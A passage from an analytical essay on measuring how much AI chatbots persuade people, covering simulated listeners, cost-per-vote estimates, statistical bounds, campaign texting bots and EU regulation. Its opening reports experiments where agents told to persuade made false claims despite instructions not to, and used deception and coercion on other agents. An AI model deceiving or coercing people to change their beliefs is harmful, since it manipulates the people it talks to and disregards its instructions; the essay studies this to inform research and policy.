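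The third estimate also assumes that the instruction affects the outcome only through the attempt, which is not entirely true here. Reviewers in the baseline runs decided once, while instructed agents could keep trying after a rejection. Allowing for such effects lowers the estimate to about 36 points for deception and 6 for coercion. The labels are also imprecise, since 57 percent of the "persuasion" conversations contained a false claim despite instructions not to make one.

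In another task, two agents negotiated a meeting time. Instructing the first agent to persuade raised its share of meetings at the preferred time from 2.7 to 36.3 percent, and θ for that outcome is at least 35 percent. The agent's average score barely changed because another 35 percent of negotiations ended with no meeting. In a fifth task, persuasion raised the share of research agents that moved towards an unproductive project by 21.4 percentage points.

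### Do models change their minds as people do?

Simulated listeners can replace people only if they respond to the same arguments. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of these replies, each with one that had changed the poster's view and one that hadn't. They then asked eight models to play the poster and judge each reply separately.

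The models were wrong 41 to 46 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for coin flips. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Some disagreement is inevitable, since the models had only the posters' writing to go on, and another person playing the poster would also make mistakes.

The errors also make the overall rate wrong. By design, half the replies had changed the poster's view. Judging from the error rates, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80 percent of all the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33 percent. When the researchers asked Gemini to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer instead of playing the poster, its figure fell to about 20 percent. Changing only the prompt thus cut the treated rate by three-quarters. Using several models as listeners gives little protection,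 because the models agreed with each other far more than with people.

*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) studied how beliefs change during a conversation by having people rate a claim after every message from GPT-5. The researchers found two patterns in 84 of these conversations. In 44, people hardly changed their ratings, and in the other 40, they changed them a lot early on and then went partly back.

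Moore and colleagues built a listener that keeps a numerical record of several related beliefs. It splits each message into separate claims and adjusts the beliefs they bear on before writing a reply. A language model rated how human the conversations looked, and gave this listener 81 out of 100, real people 80 and an ordinary language model 64. These ratings are weaker evidence than they seem because a language model assigned them. In a more direct test, the researchers matched simulated listeners to real people with similar starting beliefs and compared their final beliefs. The average errors were 0.143 for the new listener and 0.145 for the ordinary one, too close to show which was more accurate, and the test covered only one claim.

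The ordinary listener had a more obvious fault. A persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" (or false) moved its belief more than GPT-5's arguments did. In one case on internet censorship, GPT-5 moved the listener's belief by less than one point out of 100, while repetition moved it by 89. The repeating persuader ranked second against five advanced models with this listener and last with the new one. Training a model to persuade the ordinary listener might therefore teach it to repeat itself.

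Better simulations could fix these faults, but we still couldn't fully check their estimates of θ. We can compare a simulator's control and treated rates with people's, overall and within any group. But no human data show both the control answer and the treated answer of the same person, so we can't check how the simulator pairs them. If an experiment on people puts θ between 17 and 25 percent, a simulator that gives 40 percent is wrong. But one simulator that gives 18 percent and another that gives 24 could both match every rate we can measure, and running them more would not tell us which is right about people.

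## How many people would be persuaded outside the study?

Most persuasion experiments measure effects on paid participants. The number of people a chatbot would persuade among the general public also depends on how many would talk to it and how long the effect would last. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) tried to account for both factors and estimate the cost per vote.

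### From $2.39 a conversation to $48 a vote

In December 2024, Chen and colleagues recruited 5,198 Americans through Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the number as 5,150, based on the version later published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*. Some participants talked to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition. Others watched a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for the same policy, and a placebo group watched an unrelated video.

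The chatbot and the teacher each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points five weeks later. Chen and colleagues use these rounded figures in their calculation. Their appendix gives the chatbot's effect on the tuition question as 15.5 points immediately and 6.9 points five weeks later. Averaged over all three immigration questions in the survey, the effects were 12.4 and 5.3 points.

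A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 30- to 60-second campaign advertisements on three issues. The average effects of the chatbot and the advertisements across these issues differed by only 0.1 points.

A conversation on Prolific costs about $2.39, including the participant's pay, Prolific's fees and the cost of running the model. Dividing by the five-week effect gives the cost per vote:

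$2.39 / 0.05 = $47.80, or about $48

With the appendix's 6.9 points, it would be $35.

Recruiting people through Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, cost more. Chen and colleagues spent $199.74 on advertisements there and got 55 conversations in which the person typed at least one message. Including the cost of the model, that came to $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per vote. When they offered people $1 to talk, the cost fell to $53 per vote, although 59 percent of those who opened the chat typed nothing. The published version of the paper gives a range of $48 to $75 per vote, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning.

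### What the $48 buys

Chen and colleagues call this a cost per "persuaded voter" in some places and per "net vote" in others. The 5 points are a net change, so the two are equal only if the chatbot pushes nobody away. If the backlash share is 2 percent, the chatbot must have won over 7 people in every 100.

| Backlash share | Won over per 100 conversations | Cost per person won over | Cost per net supporter |
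|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | $48 | $48 |
| 2% | 7 | $34 | $48 |
| 5% | 10 | $24 | $48 |

A campaign should use the last column to set its budget. For someone worried about how cheaply an AI system can change minds, $48 is the highest cost per person persuaded that is consistent with a 5-point effect. The true cost is lower if the system also pushed some people the other way.

The word "voter" also goes beyond the data, because the researchers measured support for policies, not votes. A person can come to support in-state tuition and still vote for a candidate who opposes it. If only one in five of the net supporters changed their vote as a result, each net vote would cost about $240.

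The comparison with traditional campaigning depends even more on an assumption. Chen and colleagues assumed that a chatbot conversation would keep its full experimental effect in the real world but that a video advertisement would keep only 1 percent. That was the lowest estimate for video among the 12 academics and campaign practitioners they surveyed, whose median estimate was 14 percent.

At the 2024 election's prices of about $50 per thousand views, the advertisement costs $100 per vote using the 1 percent figure and about $7 using the median. It is cheaper than the chatbot if it keeps at least a little over 2 percent of its experimental effect.

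Chen and colleagues chose the 1 percent because real campaigns often have very small effects and experts tend to overestimate them. Discounting the advertisement more heavily also makes some sense, since people can look away from a video, but typing replies takes some attention. But keeping 100 percent of the chatbot's effect is generous, because Prolific participants seemed from the transcripts to be more persuadable, or more willing to engage, than people who came from Meta. If the chatbot also kept only 14 percent, its cheapest votes would cost about $340 each.

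A low cost per vote doesn't help much if the method can win few votes in total. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, so an AI system that talked to all of them would gain about 5,500 net votes. Chen and colleagues estimated that showing the paid Meta advertisement to 130 million adults would gain about 57,000.

### When most people decline to talk

A campaign can offer everyone a conversation, but it can't make them have it. Suppose researchers randomly choose who gets the offer, and nobody can use the chatbot without one. Even if the chatbot pushes nobody away, we then know only a range for θ. The bounds that Jun and Lee derived for this problem simplify to

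(s − p0) / (1 − p0) ≤ θ ≤ (a + 1 − e − p0) / (1 − p0)

where p0 is support among people who got no offer and s is support among everyone who got one, including those who declined. The share of this second group who have the conversation is e, and the share who have it and then support the position is a.

The lower bound assumes that the chatbot would have persuaded none of the people who declined. The upper bound assumes that all of them would have supported the position if they had talked to it.

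Suppose a city offers 1,000 residents a conversation about the congestion charge, and 200 accept. Afterwards, 120 of those 200 support the charge, and so do 300 of the 800 who declined. In a comparison group of 1,000 who got no offer, 400 support it. Because residents were assigned to the groups at random, the comparison group should also contain about 800 people who would have declined, 300 of them supporters. The other 100 supporters must be among the 200 who would have accepted.

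| | People | Support without the offer | Support with the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would accept | 200 | 100 | 120 |
| Would decline | 800 | 300 | 300 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 400 | 420 |

If there is no backlash, the chatbot persuaded 20 of the 100 available people who accepted, a persuasion rate of 20 percent. For the whole city, the lower bound is 20 out of 600, or 3 percent. The upper bound also counts the 500 people who declined and don't support the charge, for a total of 520 out of 600, or 87 percent. If backlash is possible, the ranges are 20 to 100 percent for those who accept and 3 to 100 percent for the city.

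A company might publish how many people used its chatbot but not what those people later supported. Jun and Lee show that the upper bound is then below 100 percent only if the share who talk exceeds the share of the offered group who support the position. Here 20 percent talked and 42 percent supported the charge, so usage figures alone would leave the upper bound at 100 percent.

Real campaigns get far fewer replies. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) describes a group that texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided and offered them a virtual assistant that promoted the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Just over 10,000 people replied, or about 1 percent. If those conversations had the 5-point effect from the tuition experiment, they produced about 500 net votes, or less than 0.05 percent of the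 people texted.

An experiment that randomized the texts would almost certainly miss an effect this small. Researchers would need about 19 million voters in each group, roughly three times the population of Wisconsin, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

They could do much better by texting everyone and then randomly assigning those who reply to either the persuasive assistant or a neutral one. With 5,000 people in each group, the standard error would be about one percentage point, so a 5-point effect would be easy to detect. This wouldn't measure how persuadable the 99 percent who don't reply are, but a campaign sending the same texts wouldn't get replies from them either.

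### People who leave before the follow-up

Only 3,412 of the participants in the first tuition experiment answered the survey five weeks later. About 35 percent of people in the chatbot groups did not answer, compared with 32 percent in the placebo group.

Suppose 45 percent of the remaining chatbot participants and 40 percent of the remaining placebo participants supported in-state tuition. (These levels are invented to fit the 5-point effect.) If the missing people could hold any opinion, the average effect could be anywhere from −30 to +37 points.

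Possebom and Riva faced a similar problem when they studied a Colombian job-training programme, because they could observe whether someone had a formal job only if that person was working. They derived bounds on the equivalent of the persuasion rate for people who would be working with or without the training. In the tuition experiment, the corresponding group is everyone who would answer the follow-up survey whichever condition they were in.

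To apply this approach, we assume that the chatbot may drive people out of the study but never keeps anyone in it. Of every 100 people assigned to the placebo, 68 answer the follow-up. Of these, 65 would also have answered after the chatbot, and 3 would not have. We can't tell which 3, but the control rate among the other 65 must be between 37 percent (if all 3 support in-state tuition) and 42 percent (if none do).

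The treated rate for this group is 45 percent, because everyone who answers after the chatbot would also have answered after the placebo. With no backlash, θ is therefore between 5 and 12 percent, while ignoring the missing people would have given a single figure of 8 percent. If backlash is possible, the range is 5 to 77 percent.

These bounds cover about two-thirds of the original participants. The people who stayed were similar across conditions in age, ideology and the other characteristics that Chen and colleagues checked. This similarity supports the comparison between groups, but it doesn't show that people who answer a second survey are as persuadable as people who don't.

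### How long the effect lasts

The 13-point change at the start and the 5-point change at five weeks are both net changes, and the people persuaded at five weeks may not be the same ones as at the start. Someone may leave the conversation unconvinced, think about it for a week and then be persuaded. The fall from 13 points to 5 therefore doesn't show that 8 of every 13 persuaded people changed back. Even with no backlash at either time, we know only that at most 5 of the original 13 are still persuaded.

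How much the effect fades also depends on the measure. About 45 percent of the effect on support for in-state tuition remained after five weeks, compared with 57 percent of the effect on the average score across the three immigration questions. Someone who drifts back slightly can fall below the cut-off for support while keeping most of the change in their score.

In an election, the effect that matters is the one on polling day. A campaign that held its conversations the day before might get the full 13 points, at about $18 per net supporter instead of $48. These experiments tested only one conversation per person. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them, though keeping people talking for months would cost more.

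### What real campaigns show so far

The experimental effects are large. In the comparison of AI systems with elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found that none of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders exceeded the AI average. But the conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the AI systems' replies averaged 294 words. When the researchers limited an AI system to roughly the speed and message length of a human debater, its effect fell from about 14 points to about 10.

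This matters for campaign texts, which have to be short. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* reports that Convos, the company behind the Wisconsin assistant, advises campaigns to have their bots write a sentence, introduce themselves and ask a question. Another company, Vector Political, had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, again about 1 percent. A partner there said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond. The two figures may be compatible if people receive several texts each, or if many responses are too short to count as conversations.

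CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reported that by late October a growing number of midterm campaigns were trying such bots, including that of Ace Parsi, a West Virginia Democrat who describes himself as "personally pretty against AI." No randomized trial of these bots during the midterms seems to have appeared yet, and the companies' figures show only how many people talked to them.

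People also consult chatbots without any campaign asking them to. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey in which 8 percent of American adults reported using a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. It also describes research on chat logs in which users asked mostly factual political questions, such as when the election was, and asked for a judgment far less often.

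ChatGPT's answers rarely contain open advocacy. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the chatbot political questions from their own accounts just before the midterms. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice endorsed a candidate. Answers leaned slightly more towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations, when ChatGPT's memory of past conversations was switched on. The audit did not measure whether this slant affected users. If it does, much of the effect will fall on people who already support that party, whom θ excludes.

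Ben Tappin worked on both the debater and petition experiments, yet in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* he calls concern about mass political persuasion by chatbots "rather overblown". He thinks the main obstacle is getting people's attention, since few will discuss politics with a persuasive bot for 5 to 10 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues likewise suggest in their petition study that exposure or engagement may limit persuasion more than technique does.

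I find this convincing for campaign bots, but less so for chatbots that people already use. Suppose a popular chatbot began to favor one party, and this shifted the votes of the 8 percent of adults who consult it about elections by a net one percentage point. That would be about 200,000 votes across the United States, several times the Meta estimate, with no need to recruit anyone. It is still only 0.08 percent of all adults, too few to notice in the election results. The absence of a visible effect in 2026 is therefore good evidence against huge effects, but weak evidence against effects that could decide a close race.

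### Which number a decision needs

An election result depends on the net change in votes. A campaign can estimate this change by randomizing whom it contacts and comparing everyone it contacted, including people who didn't reply, with everyone it didn't contact. But the comparison has to be with a realistic alternative. Tappin points out that a campaign without a chatbot might have reached the same people with an advertisement, and the evidence on whether chatbots work better than video advertisements is mixed.

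A regulator concerned about each person manipulated needs the gross number instead. With a 5-point effect and a backlash share of 2 percent, the chatbot persuades 700 of every 10,000 people who talk to it. The total is 900 if the regulator also counts the people pushed away.

To estimate how likely it is that a chatbot caused a belief someone already holds, we need the backward persuasion rate. In Google DeepMind's investment experiment, the explicitly steered chatbot strengthened 49 percent of eligible beliefs and the information cards strengthened 17 percent, so the rate was at least (49 − 17)/49, or about two-thirds. This is an average for the people in the experiment. It applies to a particular user only if that user resembles them and would otherwise have read something like the cards.

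The European Union's AI Act comes closest to this individual question. Tappin explains that Article 5(1)(a) prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that cause someone to take "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken" and that cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. For one person, the quoted condition means that Y(1) is 1 and Y(0) is 0. Tappin found nothing in the Act or its guidelines that specifies the alternative, which might be no AI system, a different version of the same one, or whatever else the person would have consulted. A company's liability could depend on which alternative is used, and fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of global turnover.

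Developers' own thresholds are less specific. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as the expected result. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, requires developers who sign it to assess harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Neither document sets a minimum persuasion rate or requires developers to report a model's persuasion rate.
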